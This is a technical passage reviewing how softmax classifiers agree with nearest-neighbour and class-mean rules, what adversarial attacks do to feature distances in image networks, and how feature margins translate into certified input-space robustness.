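Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, measured how often softmax and k-NN with k = 30 give the same label, using distances in the layer just before softmax. They trained a deep network (Wide-ResNet 28-10), a small, older one (LeNet) and a two-layer network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On test images, agreement increased during training and with network depth, approaching 100 per cent for Wide-ResNet.

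They found that two linear classifiers fitted to the same features, a support vector machine and logistic regression, also gave the same label as softmax with very high probability. Nearly any sensible rule classifies well once the classes form separate clusters, so these matching rates are weak evidence that the network works like k-NN in particular.

How closely softmax resembles k-NN also depends on how well the network has learned. Cohen and colleagues trained the deep network on random labels, which it can only memorise. After it memorised them, the output probabilities of softmax and k-NN became almost identical on training images but diverged on test images. They saw a weaker version of this effect with true labels when they encouraged overfitting by using fewer images and omitting the usual safeguards against it. They conclude that k-NN behaviour on new data is a sign of generalisation.

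*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) disputes the comparison between networks and k-NN, which it finds to be qualitatively different. Networks have one way to learn but many ways to memorise, whereas the training data and settings completely determine a k-NN classifier. The objection is strongest for k-NN on raw inputs, but Cohen and colleagues rebuild k-NN on each network's own features, so their classifier changes with the network.

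Some later figures suggest less agreement. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, replaced a network's output for a test image with the average of its outputs for the three nearest training images, measuring distances in a layer slightly before the last feature layer. If the accuracies of two rules differ by some percentage of the images, the rules must disagree on at least that percentage. The table gives the accuracies and this minimum disagreement.

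| Network and data | Softmax accuracy | Neighbours only | Least disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 85.3% | 0.1% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 79.9% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 44.8% | 5.7% |

The true disagreement could be much larger, as high as 29.5 per cent for ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 if the two rules never misclassified the same image. VGG-13 on CIFAR-100 clearly departs from near-perfect agreement, though the earlier layer and smaller number of neighbours may explain part of the difference from Cohen and colleagues' results.

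Schneider also reports agreement of 98.8 to 99.3 per cent for three ImageNet networks, but this compares each network with a blend in which the network's own output has a weight of 88 per cent and the three neighbours share the remaining 12. Agreement with the neighbours alone may well be lower.

#### Agreement with nearest neighbours in input space

A network that agrees almost perfectly with nearest neighbours in feature space can still disagree often with nearest neighbours in pixel space, at least on photographs. In Hagai and Weiss's two-class problems, standard networks disagreed with nearest neighbours in pixel space at least 11 per cent of the time. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the networks of Papyan and colleagues reached an accuracy of 89 to 91 per cent, while the estimated ceiling for 1-NN on pixels is 75 per cent, so the two methods must disagree on at least about 14 per cent of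 the images.

### Where agreement weakens

#### Test data

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the training features of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 collapse but its test features do not. This is compatible with the falling disagreement on test images, because agreement between softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule depends on the weights, biases and training means, and the earlier calculation holds for any z. The two can therefore agree on every test image even if the test features are widely scattered.

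Test features have to be scattered to some extent. If softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule both label a picture of a dog "cat", its feature vector is closer to the cat mean than to the dog mean. In a network with 89 per cent accuracy that always agrees with the nearest-class-mean rule, about one test feature in nine is closest to the wrong mean. The same paper describes settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance, so collapse does not guarantee a good classifier.

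#### Classes of unequal size

Suppose two classes form round clouds in feature space, each with variance σ² in every direction, and their means are a distance D apart. If class 1 has n_1 training examples and class 2 has n_2, the ideal softmax boundary is not halfway between the means. It is closer to the mean of the rarer class by

σ² · ln(n_1/n_2) / D

With σ = 1, D = 4 and a hundred times as many examples of class 1, the shift is 1.15, more than half the distance from the midpoint to the mean of the rarer class. The nearest-class-mean rule does not use class sizes, so its boundary stays at the midpoint. If the clouds shrink to σ = 0.1 while the means stay in place, the shift falls to about 0.01, so complete collapse would remove the disagreement in this simple case.

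*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) reviews work on *minority collapse*, in which the weight vectors of small classes merge during training if the class sizes are unequal enough. Among classes with identical weight vectors, the one with the largest bias always has the highest score, but the nearest-class-mean rule can still separate them if their means differ. One remedy is to fix the weight vectors as a simplex before training. In a simplified model, neural collapse then occurs even when class sizes are unequal.

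#### More classes than dimensions

When K is larger than d + 1, the means can no longer form a simplex, but the labels can still agree because the calculation doesn't depend on equal angles. For example, in two dimensions, twelve class means anywhere on a circle around the origin give perfect agreement if the weights equal the means and there are no biases. Agreement depends on whether training still produces means of equal length and weights aligned with them when there are so many classes.

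#### Language models

In language models, training apparently doesn't align the weight vectors with the class means. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with up to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The models choose among 29,233 tokens and have between 64 and 1,024 feature dimensions. In larger and longer-trained models, the features of each class were less scattered and the class means were more evenly spread over a sphere, but the weight vectors did not align with those means as the models grew.

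Softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule still agreed on far more validation tokens than they would by chance, and the agreement generally increased with model size and training. Chance is a very low standard here, because two rules that pick tokens uniformly at random would agree only about once in 29,000 cases. Two rules that merely favour common tokens would agree much more often.

Ambiguity is another obstacle, which most image data sets hardly have. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. The model gives this opening a single feature vector, which counts towards the class mean of every token that follows it. If a rare token occurs only after this opening, its class mean is that feature vector, at a distance of zero, while the comma's mean is an average over many contexts. The nearest-class-mean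 rule therefore picks the rare token, while a well-trained softmax picks the comma. More training wouldn't remove this disagreement, because softmax is right and the nearest-class-mean rule ignores how often each token follows the opening.

*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained small next-token models on data with equally common classes. Points in the same class moved closer together during training, and the class means tended to move towards a simplex, especially in the larger models. This suggests that unequal token frequencies and ambiguous tokens, rather than next-token prediction itself, cause much of the departure from this pattern in ordinary text.

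Agreement may still be a useful indicator within one kind of model. Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss, slightly more than any other measure of collapse they tried. The models were small and trained for a single pass through the data, so the link may not hold for large ones.

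### Measuring the matching rate

The *matching rate* of two rules f and g is the share of inputs to which they give the same label:

matching rate = (number of inputs x with f(x) = g(x)) / (number of inputs)

To measure how often a nearest-site rule agrees with softmax, one passes the training set through the trained network, stores either the class means or all the feature vectors, and then labels separate test inputs with both rules. The agreement rate depends on the layer, the distance measure and, for k-NN, on k, so a rate reported without these details is hard to interpret. Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 100 disagreements among 10,000 test images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

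It also helps to count agreement separately for inputs that softmax labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly, because even two unrelated rules agree on at least 90 per cent of inputs if both are 95 per cent accurate. Agreement on the inputs that softmax gets wrong better shows whether the rules have more in common than their accuracy.

Two classifiers can have a perfect matching rate and still differ greatly in robustness. In the three-class example with zero biases, softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule agree on all the training features. At the mean of class 2, the feature margin is 0.87 under the nearest-class-mean rule but only 0.52 under softmax. At the mean of class 1, it is 0.87 under the nearest-class-mean rule and 1.21 under softmax. The two rules have different boundaries, but they agree on the training features because none lie between those boundaries.

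The same thing can happen in real networks. Schneider finds that class boundaries run through sparse regions of feature space, where a few training examples strongly influence the boundaries' exact position. In all three ImageNet networks, the images whose label changed in his blend were on average farther from their nearest training images than the other images were. Clean test sets contain few such images, but an attacker tries to move an input across these sparse regions.

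A more informative comparison therefore includes distances as well as labels. For each test feature, one can compute the feature margin under softmax and under the nearest-class-mean rule. The bisector formula, with class means as sites, gives the nearest-class-mean margin, while the margin for 1-NN in feature space requires the quadratic programs. One can also report the matching rate separately for inputs with small and large softmax margins, or test both rules at points on the line between the features of two differently labelled images. Some of these points may not be the features of any possible image, so disagreement there shows that the boundaries differ but not that an attacker could exploit the difference.

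## What adversarial inputs do to distances in feature space

An attacker tries to make a small change to an image's pixels that moves its features into or across the sparse regions between classes. Neural collapse describes only the features of the training images, so it does not determine how hard this is.

### Collapsed features under attack

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how attacks change the features of image networks. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using standard training, adversarial training and TRADES. Training lasted 400 epochs, long enough for the networks to fit the training images. The main experiments use l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 in both robust training and the attacks.

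The table shows the CIFAR-10 networks at the end of training. Relative scatter is the trace of Σ_B†Σ_W, where † marks a generalised inverse. It measures the spread within classes (Σ_W) relative to the spread of the class means (Σ_B), and is zero under perfect collapse.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean training images | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
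| Accuracy on attacked training images | about 0% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Relative scatter, clean images | falls towards zero | falls towards zero | about ten times the value for adversarial training |
| Relative scatter, attacked images | stays high | falls, but less than for clean images | about ten times the value for adversarial training |
| Class means of attacked images | no regular arrangement | same simplex as for clean images | no simplex |

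The size of the change does not explain why the standard networks fail. Su and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value. Over 3,072 values, this noise has an l2 length of about 1.74, the same as the longest change the attacker can make, but it weakened the collapse only slightly.

#### The leap to another class

The table groups attacked images by their true labels. In a standard network, the attack scatters the dog pictures among the cats, frogs and other classes, so their average is not close to any clean class mean. Su and colleagues also grouped the images by the label the network gave them. The images mislabelled as cats, for example, had an average feature vector that pointed from the global mean in almost the same direction as the average of the clean cats. The paper calls this "cluster leaping". The directions of two clean class means,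 by contrast, are about 96 degrees apart.

The attack did not have to produce this pattern, because it only raises the loss for the correct label. It could do that by moving the features just past the nearest boundary or to a position between several other classes.

Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack to make the network label the images of each class as the next class in the list, and it succeeded on every image. The attacked class means were again separated by equal angles, as in a simplex, and lined up with the softmax weights of their target classes. But their lengths differed, and the individual features remained scattered. The claim in the paper's introduction that attacked features lie "almost exactly in the target class-mean vertex" is too strong, because the measurements support the direction much better than the exact position.

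If the centred class means have equal length, however, the direction of z − μ_G alone determines which class mean is closest to z. When the weights and biases also meet the conditions for agreement, the nearest-class-mean rule makes the same mistake as softmax on every attacked image.

The published matching rates do not test this directly. Su and colleagues plot the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule and its matching rate with the network, and report that the two curves coincide on attacked training images. A standard network's output on these images is almost always wrong, so the rule can't both match it and be right. The two rates could then coincide only at about 50 per cent or less, whereas the leap implies a matching rate near 100 per cent and an accuracy near zero in the last feature layer. Su and colleagues presumably measured matching against the network's label for the clean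 image.

#### A large feature margin with a tiny input margin

A standard network can therefore classify almost exactly as a nearest-class-mean rule does in feature space and still have a tiny input margin. At practically every CIFAR-10 training image, the l-infinity margin of these networks was below 8/255, or 0.031. Training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in l-infinity pixel distance, so a 1-NN rule using that distance has a margin of at least half that, 0.106, at each training image.

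A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose class A has one training point at 0 and class B has one at 1. The feature map outputs −1 for every input up to 0.01, rises linearly to +1 at 0.03, and stays at +1 above that. The training features are then exactly −1 and +1, a perfectly collapsed arrangement for two classes. With weights of −1 and +1 and no biases, softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule agree on every input.

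The feature margin at class A's training point is 1, half the distance between the class means. But the label changes at an input of 0.02, and an input of 0.03 has exactly the features of class B. If the feature map rose between 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the input margin would be 0.5, but the training features and the softmax layer would be the same, so we can't distinguish the two networks by measuring collapse on the training points.

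Su and colleagues note that early work, including that of Papyan and colleagues, credited neural collapse with making networks more robust. Collapse separates the classes as widely as possible in feature space, but a steep feature map can cancel out this advantage.

### What robust training changes

In the example, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 would rule out the first feature map and allow the second, because it requires the label to stay the same for all inputs up to 0.1. Su and colleagues found that adversarial training also keeps the features of attacked images near the right class mean. By the end of training, the class means of the clean and attacked images formed the same simplex, although the features of the attacked images were more scattered around it.

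The angle between the two sets of class means first grew during training and then gradually shrank. Su and colleagues explain that the network starts with poorly separated classes, so an attack cannot yet move features far from their clean class mean. As clean accuracy improves, separate clusters form and attacks become more successful, until the network also learns to resist them.

From this they conclude that the class means provide a simple and robust nearest-neighbour classifier. However, their attacks targeted the network's softmax output. An attack aimed at the class means could do more damage wherever the two rules differ.

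The conclusion also applies only to training images. On attacked test images, the robust networks were less than 40 per cent accurate and their features did not form a simplex. The long training may be partly responsible, since both robust methods overfitted severely. At a similar attack size, the TRADES network of Yang and colleagues was 48.6 per cent accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 test images.

The TRADES results show that a network can be robust on its training images with much weaker neural collapse. The TRADES loss is the usual loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the output probabilities for a clean image and its attacked version. Both terms fell to nearly zero, but the features remained about ten times as scattered as after adversarial training and did not approach a simplex. The paper describes this as "no" neural collapse, though its measurements show a difference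 of degree.

The degree of collapse is a poor indicator of robustness, because standard networks collapse without becoming robust and TRADES networks become robust with little collapse. Results on CIFAR-100 led to the same conclusions. Attacks of 2/255 and 4/255 disrupted the standard networks' collapse less than attacks of 8/255, and networks trained with smaller budgets also gave intermediate results.

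### Why early layers seem more robust

Su and colleagues also calculated class means for the features after each block of layers. In the early layers of standard networks, the features of attacked images were as tightly clustered as those of clean images. A nearest-class-mean rule in these layers correctly labelled about 40 per cent of attacked images in both the training and test data, while the full network correctly labelled almost none.

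This does not make the early layers a robust classifier. The attack targets the final output, so it can leave early features almost unchanged as long as later layers amplify the small difference. An attack on an early-layer rule would have to change those features directly. The 40 per cent accuracy is also low for ten classes, and it may be close to the rule's accuracy on clean images, since clean and attacked images have very similar early-layer features.

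Early-layer rules in adversarially trained networks scored lower on attacked images. But Su and colleagues attacked each network separately, so the two results are not directly comparable, as they point out. Changes that fool a robust network may well also alter early-layer features more.

### Giving one image the features of another

An attacker can also try to match the features of a particular image. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed that a barely visible change can make an image's internal features resemble those of a completely different natural image. Engstrom and colleagues' dog with the features of a crab is another example.

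As in that example, the attacker needs a target image instead of a target label, but can match the target image's features in any layer. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that Sabour and colleagues converted the altered input's features back into pictures. These reconstructions resembled the target image, although the altered input still looked like the original.

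Feature imitation is a more serious problem for nearest-neighbour rules than a shift of the features towards another class. Suppose the altered image's features are a distance r from those of a training image t. If every training image with a different label from t is more than 2r from t in feature space, the triangle inequality guarantees that 1-NN on the features gives the altered image t's label. Replacing softmax with a search for the nearest training features therefore gives no protection if the attacker can make r small enough. This is easier in a collapsed network, where the features of different classes are far apart, so r does not have to be very small.

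### Nearest neighbours in every layer as a defence

If adversarial inputs easily mislead only the last layers, a classifier could also use features from earlier layers. Papernot and McDaniel proposed this in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). Their method passes all training images through a trained network and stores the features from several layers. For a new image, it finds the nearest stored features in each layer and combines their labels to choose a class.

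The method also gives each prediction a *credibility* score. It counts the neighbours from classes other than the predicted one and compares this count with those for a separate set of calibration images. Credibility is low when the count is unusually large. Papernot and McDaniel expected adversarial examples to have low credibility, which would let the method detect them even when it mislabelled them.

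They tested the method with an attack in which the attacker knew about the defence and tried to imitate another image's first-layer features. The attacker assumes that images with similar first-layer features will also have similar features in later layers. Imitating one image closely is harder than necessary, since the attacker only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class across all layers.

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) rebuilt the Deep k-NN defence for MNIST digits with 75 neighbours per layer. It repeated the original test and compared it with its own attack, which accounts for neighbours in all the layers. On clean digits, Deep k-NN was 98.8 per cent accurate and the network alone was 99.2 per cent accurate.

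| Limit on the change | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity of 0.2 | 88.9% | 17.4% |
| l2 of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| No fixed l2 limit, but larger changes penalised | 16.0% | 0.0% |

In the last row, successful changes averaged 3.46 in l2 length with the original type of attack and 2.16 with the new one. At an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. These limits are large, and Sitawarin and Wagner concede that a few of their altered digits look ambiguous to people, such as a four with its top nearly closed. But the large limits don't explain the gap between the attacks, because both had the same limits in the first two rows.

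One of their examples, a six that the attack caused to be classified as a five, fits the findings of Su and colleagues. Most of its nearest neighbours in the first layer were still sixes, but most in the two middle layers and almost all in the last layer were fives, so the sixes were outvoted.

#### Whether credibility detects the attack

Most of the adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.1, but rejecting all images below that threshold would reduce the accuracy on clean digits from 98.8 to 91.2 per cent. It would also miss 28 per cent of the adversarial examples at an l-infinity limit of 0.2, and 43 per cent at 0.3. At the smaller limit, about 23 per cent of all digits would still be accepted with a wrong label.

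Although the attack was not designed to raise credibility, its successful examples had an average credibility of 0.38, well above the threshold, when the l2 limit was about 3.5. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a better warning sign than the softmax probability and regard the general approach as promising.

#### Comparing features with pixels

Under the same l-infinity limit of 0.2, k-NN on raw pixels kept an accuracy of 85.1 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for Deep k-NN. The pixel result is only an upper bound, and apparently a loose one, so this comparison does not establish that the move to learned features made nearest neighbours less robust. For 1-NN on MNIST pixels, the exact method described earlier gave an accuracy of 73 per cent at an l-infinity limit of only 0.1. Voting among more neighbours might explain part of the difference, but the attack probably also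 missed many changes that would have succeeded.

### Later attempts to defend the features

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, proposed a defence that applies k-NN to a single layer of a network that maps images to features robustly. They report that fooling it took an average l2 change of 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10, and that the defence beat the best existing ones.

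*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* argues that a robust network reacts little to small changes in its input, so it has trouble separating two very similar images from different classes. k-NN can change its label abruptly between such images, provided that distances in the feature space are meaningful. The defence therefore relies on a robust network for a stable feature space and on k-NN for detailed boundaries.

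The reported distances come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true average margin. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes an attack that found smaller changes than Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack in every experiment. The true margins of their defence are therefore probably smaller than first reported.

#### Training the neighbours to be robust

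Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, tried to make the features themselves suitable for a robust nearest-neighbour vote. Their method, Adversarial Soft k-NN, replaces the vote with a smooth loss that an attacker can raise and a defender can lower during training. For an input whose correct class is y, the version for attacks is

loss = −log(S_y / Σ_c S_c)

Here S_c is e raised to the average similarity, in a chosen layer, between the input and its closest reference images from class c. One measure of similarity is the negative feature distance divided by a constant. The formula has the same form as the usual softmax loss, with similarities in place of the scores.

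Suppose there are two classes and the constant is 1. If an input's average distance to the reference images is 1 for the correct class and 2 for the other class, the loss is 0.31. An attack that reverses the two distances raises the loss to 1.31. The defence trains the network's weights to reduce the largest loss that an attack can cause.

The first result again lowered earlier estimates of robustness. On both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, the new attack reduced the accuracy of Deep k-NN by at least 13 per cent more than two older attacks did, including Sitawarin and Wagner's from 2019.

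The defence then improved on ordinary adversarial training by at least 6.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 per cent on Imagenette when the vote used a single layer. When the vote combined layers, the gains were 4.8 and 1.3 per cent. These are Wang, Chen and colleagues' own figures. The gains are smaller than the drop their new attack caused in earlier estimates, so a stronger attack could plausibly change the comparison. The baseline network already had adversarial training, so the gains don't show that nearest neighbours can make ordinary features robust.

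#### Networks built for nearest-neighbour search

The comparison is more direct for networks trained without a softmax layer. In *deep metric learning*, training brings the features of similar images together and pushes those of different images apart. The system classifies a new image by finding the closest of a set of labelled reference images, called anchors. Because it only compares features, it can handle classes absent from the training data, such as a new person's face.

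Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, attacked metric-learning networks on photographs of birds, cars and products sold online. On each data set, the closest anchor had the correct label at least 59.1 per cent of the time without an attack and at most 4.0 per cent of the time with one. The final step was an exact nearest-neighbour rule, so disagreement between softmax and nearest neighbours cannot explain the failure.

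Adversarial training is more complicated here because the loss for one image depends on its distances to others. Attacking all the images at once would take too much computation, so Panum and colleagues attacked one image in each pair or group of three. On the product photographs, this raised accuracy under attack to 53.6 per cent for l-infinity changes of up to 0.01, about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Standard training reached at best 71.8 per cent on clean images. Panum and colleagues also tested an earlier network that its developers had trained to be robust, and found it less robust than reported.

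#### Fixed centres for three-dimensional shapes

A network's class centres can also be set before training. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that recognise objects from point clouds, which are sets of three-dimensional coordinates. It arranges the softmax weight vectors as a simplex and leaves out the biases, so softmax always picks the class whose weight vector is closest to the feature vector. An additional loss pulls each feature vector towards its class's weight vector.

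This is harder with ModelNet40, a collection of 40 kinds of object, than in the usual image experiments. The collection has about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls, and some classes, such as desks and tables, have nearly the same shape. Huang and colleagues therefore let the whole simplex rotate during training, and they push similar classes apart more strongly. They report that the accuracy of the DGCNN network under attack rose from 27.2 to 80.9 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for the best competing defence.

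Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better separation between the classes. This is plausible for point clouds, where the features of different classes overlap even without an attack. But separation alone cannot explain the improvement, because the standard CIFAR-10 networks of Su and colleagues had an almost perfect simplex on their training images and no robustness at 8/255. It is therefore important how well the result holds up against attacks designed for the fixed centres, especially since Deep k-NN fell from 88.9 to 17.4 per cent when Sitawarin and Wagner designed an attack around its vote.

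## Turning a distance in feature space into a distance in input space

To turn a feature margin into a guarantee about pixels, one needs a limit on how steep the feature map is.

### The transfer rule

On a given set of inputs, the *Lipschitz constant* of a map h is the smallest number L for which

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs in the set. If L is 5, moving an input by 0.01 moves its feature vector by at most 0.05.

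Suppose that the feature margin at x is m, and that h stretches distances from x by at most L throughout the ball of radius m/L around x. For any input x′ closer to x than m/L,

|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ L·|x′ − x| < L·(m/L) = m

So h(x′) is closer to h(x) than the nearest boundary is, and the label stays the same. No change smaller than m/L can alter the label, so the input margin is at least m/L. In the three-class example, the feature margin at z was 0.283. With L = 5, the guaranteed input margin is 0.057.

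Khan and colleagues prove this rule for any classifier and any pair of metrics, and call it "somewhat trivial". They require the limit on stretching to hold between x and every other input, but their proof uses only inputs inside the ball. A smaller L may therefore be enough, because a feature map can be much less steep near x than elsewhere. The radius of the ball depends on L, so in practice one first chooses a radius r, then finds a limit L that holds within it, and takes the smaller of r and m/L as the guarantee.

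Rescaling the features changes the feature margin m and L by the same factor, so the ratio m/L, unlike m alone, does not depend on feature scale.

If L compares l2 distances, the guarantee is for changes measured in l2. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by ε produces a change of l2 length about 55ε. An l2 guarantee of 0.057 therefore covers l-infinity changes of only about 0.001, a thirtieth of the usual 8/255.

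Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors gives a valid upper bound on L, but usually a loose one, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. An estimate below the true L doesn't guarantee a minimum distance in input space.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, train networks to use a separate block of features for each class. Under the heading "Certified Robustness", they prove that a change to the feature vector cannot alter the label if it is shorter than the feature margin. They leave out L, the limit on the steepness of the feature map, so the result gives no safe distance in pixels.

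### How far the bound can be from the true margin

L describes the steepest direction of the feature map, and the boundary may lie in a different one. Take the linear map

h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 10x₂)

Its Lipschitz constant is 10. Consider two inputs that both have a feature margin of 0.283.

- The first input's boundary is a line on which the first feature is constant. To reach it, an attacker has to change x₁ by 0.283, so the input margin is 0.283.
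- The second input's boundary is a line on which the second feature is constant. A change of 0.028 in x₂ is enough, so the input margin is 0.028.

The transfer rule guarantees 0.028 in both cases. This is exact for the second input and ten times too small for the first.

For a slanted boundary, the distance in input space falls in between. If A is the matrix of the linear map and u is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, this distance is m/|Aᵀu|. In the three-class example, the boundary between classes 1 and 2 runs diagonally, |Aᵀu| is 7.11, and the input margin is 0.040.

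The nearest boundary in feature space may not be the nearest in input space. Suppose one boundary is 0.283 away along the first feature and another is 1 away along the second. The attacker can reach the second boundary by changing the input by only 0.1.

One can recover some of the loss by limiting how quickly each difference between two scores changes, instead of how quickly the whole feature vector changes. If L_ij is the Lipschitz constant of score_i − score_j as a function of the pixels, then

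input margin ≥ min over j ≠ i of (score_i − score_j) / L_ij

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) bases its robustness radius on these score differences. L_ij is never larger than L·|w_i − w_j|, so the bound is at least as good as m/L when both constants hold over the same region. The bound is exact for a linear feature map, and in the diagonal case it gives 0.8/20.1, or 0.040.

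An upper bound on the input margin requires a limit on how much h can shrink distances. Suppose the nearest boundary point in feature space is h(x′) for some input x′, and |h(x′) − h(x)| ≥ ℓ·|x′ − x| for some ℓ > 0. Then the input margin is at most m/ℓ. There is little reason to expect a useful ℓ for deep networks. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' altered image of a dog has almost the same features as an image of a crab, although the two images are far apart in pixels. The nearest boundary point may also not be the feature vector of any image, in which case an attacker has to cross the boundary somewhere else.

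### Voronoi cells seen from the input space

A feature map also changes the shape of the cells. Let the sites be the feature vectors of some inputs s_k, as they are for 1-NN on features. If the feature map is linear, the squared distance from an input's features to a site is

|Ax − As_k|² = (x − s_k)ᵀ M (x − s_k), with M = AᵀA

In the input space, the cells are therefore Voronoi cells under a different metric, in which M determines how much each direction counts. Each wall is still flat and still passes through the midpoint between its two sites, but it tilts. For training points at (0, 0) and (2, 2), the wall was the line x + y = 2. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 in the feature map changes it to x + 100y = 101, and the input margin at (0, 0) falls from 1.41 to 1.01. Because the walls are flat, the quadratic programs for 1-NN still give exact margins.

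If A maps two different inputs to the same features, the distance between them is zero, so M does not define a metric in the strict sense. If a site is a feature vector that no input can produce, the cells in input space generally form a power diagram, with an added weight that depends on the site's distance from the nearest feature vector that an input can produce.

A curved feature map generally destroys this structure. Take

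h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²)

and the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) as the sites. Both keep their coordinates in feature space, and the wall between them is the line on which the second feature is zero. In input space this wall is the parabola x₂ = −x₁². The region above the parabola is not convex, whereas the Voronoi cells of a metric with a single matrix M always are. The two sites have the same feature margin, 1, but their input margins are 1 and 0.866, because the parabola bends towards the lower one.

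One can still define the distance between two inputs as the distance between their feature vectors. The cells are then nearest-site cells again, however curved the feature map is. But an attacker who can change the pixels only by a limited amount is not limited by that distance.

### Certificates for prototypes and nearest neighbours

A nearest-prototype classifier works like 1-NN, but training chooses a small set of sites. Let d⁺ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. A change of size r alters each distance to a prototype by at most r. The lead d⁻ − d⁺ can therefore shrink by at most 2r, which gives

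margin ≥ (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

This quantity is called the *hypothesis margin*. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves the bound for distances that come from a seminorm, a measure of length that may be zero for a nonzero vector. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that the proof needs only the triangle inequality, so the bound also holds for distances between the features of a nonlinear map.

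The bound is tight in the sense that some arrangements of points attain it, but it can be well below the true margin. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and an input at (1, 3), it gives 0.54, while the wall between the prototypes is 1 away. For l2 distances, the bisector formula from the 1-NN section explains the gap:

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2|a − b|) = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 × (d⁻ + d⁺)/|a − b|

The last factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and it equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between the two prototypes. Voráček and Hein prove that the bisector bound is also never worse than the hypothesis margin in the other norms they study. They enlarge the guarantees further by excluding attacks that would push a pixel's brightness outside its permitted range.

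They show that the difficulty of computing the exact margin depends heavily on whether the walls are flat. If the classifier uses l2 distances, which give flat walls, the margin can be computed in polynomial time for attacks measured in l2, l-infinity or l1 (the sum of the absolute changes). With l1 distances, this is true only for l-infinity attacks. With l-infinity distances, the problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of attack.

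#### Measuring the attack in feature distance

On MNIST, Voráček and Hein report better l2 guarantees than those of neural networks. On CIFAR-10, classifiers that compare pixels are not accurate enough, so Voráček and Hein use LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images' features in a fixed network. LPIPS takes features from several layers, rescales them to length 1 at each position in the image, and weights them to match human judgements of similarity.

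They also measure the attack in LPIPS, so they need no Lipschitz constant. Khan and colleagues' summary gives the classifier's accuracy as 80.3 per cent on clean images and 40.5 per cent certified. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reaches 71.6 per cent on clean images and 9.8 per cent under attack. The comparison is sound in one respect, because certified accuracy can only understate robustness and accuracy under attack can only overstate it.

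However, the guarantee does not cover all small pixel changes. If a barely visible change moves the LPIPS features farther than the attacker's budget, the certificate does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

#### A feature map that cannot stretch

Sitawarin and Wagner keep the attack in pixel space and restrict the feature map instead. For the certificates in their 2019 defence paper, they train an MNIST network whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in l2, so two images are never farther apart in feature space than in pixel space. If the nearest training image in feature space has the correct class, 1-NN on the features has a guaranteed input margin of half the difference between the distance to that image and the distance to the nearest training image of another class.

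The network is an autoencoder, which is trained to compress a digit and then reconstruct it. An extra term in the loss pushes digits of different classes apart in the most compressed layer. The table gives the results for 1-NN at different depths.

| Where 1-NN measures distances | Clean accuracy | Average guaranteed l2 margin | Digits guaranteed at 0.5 | Digits guaranteed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
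| Pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81% | 41% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80% | 36% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76% | 27% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35% | 0.1% |
| Most compressed layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 27% | 0.01% |

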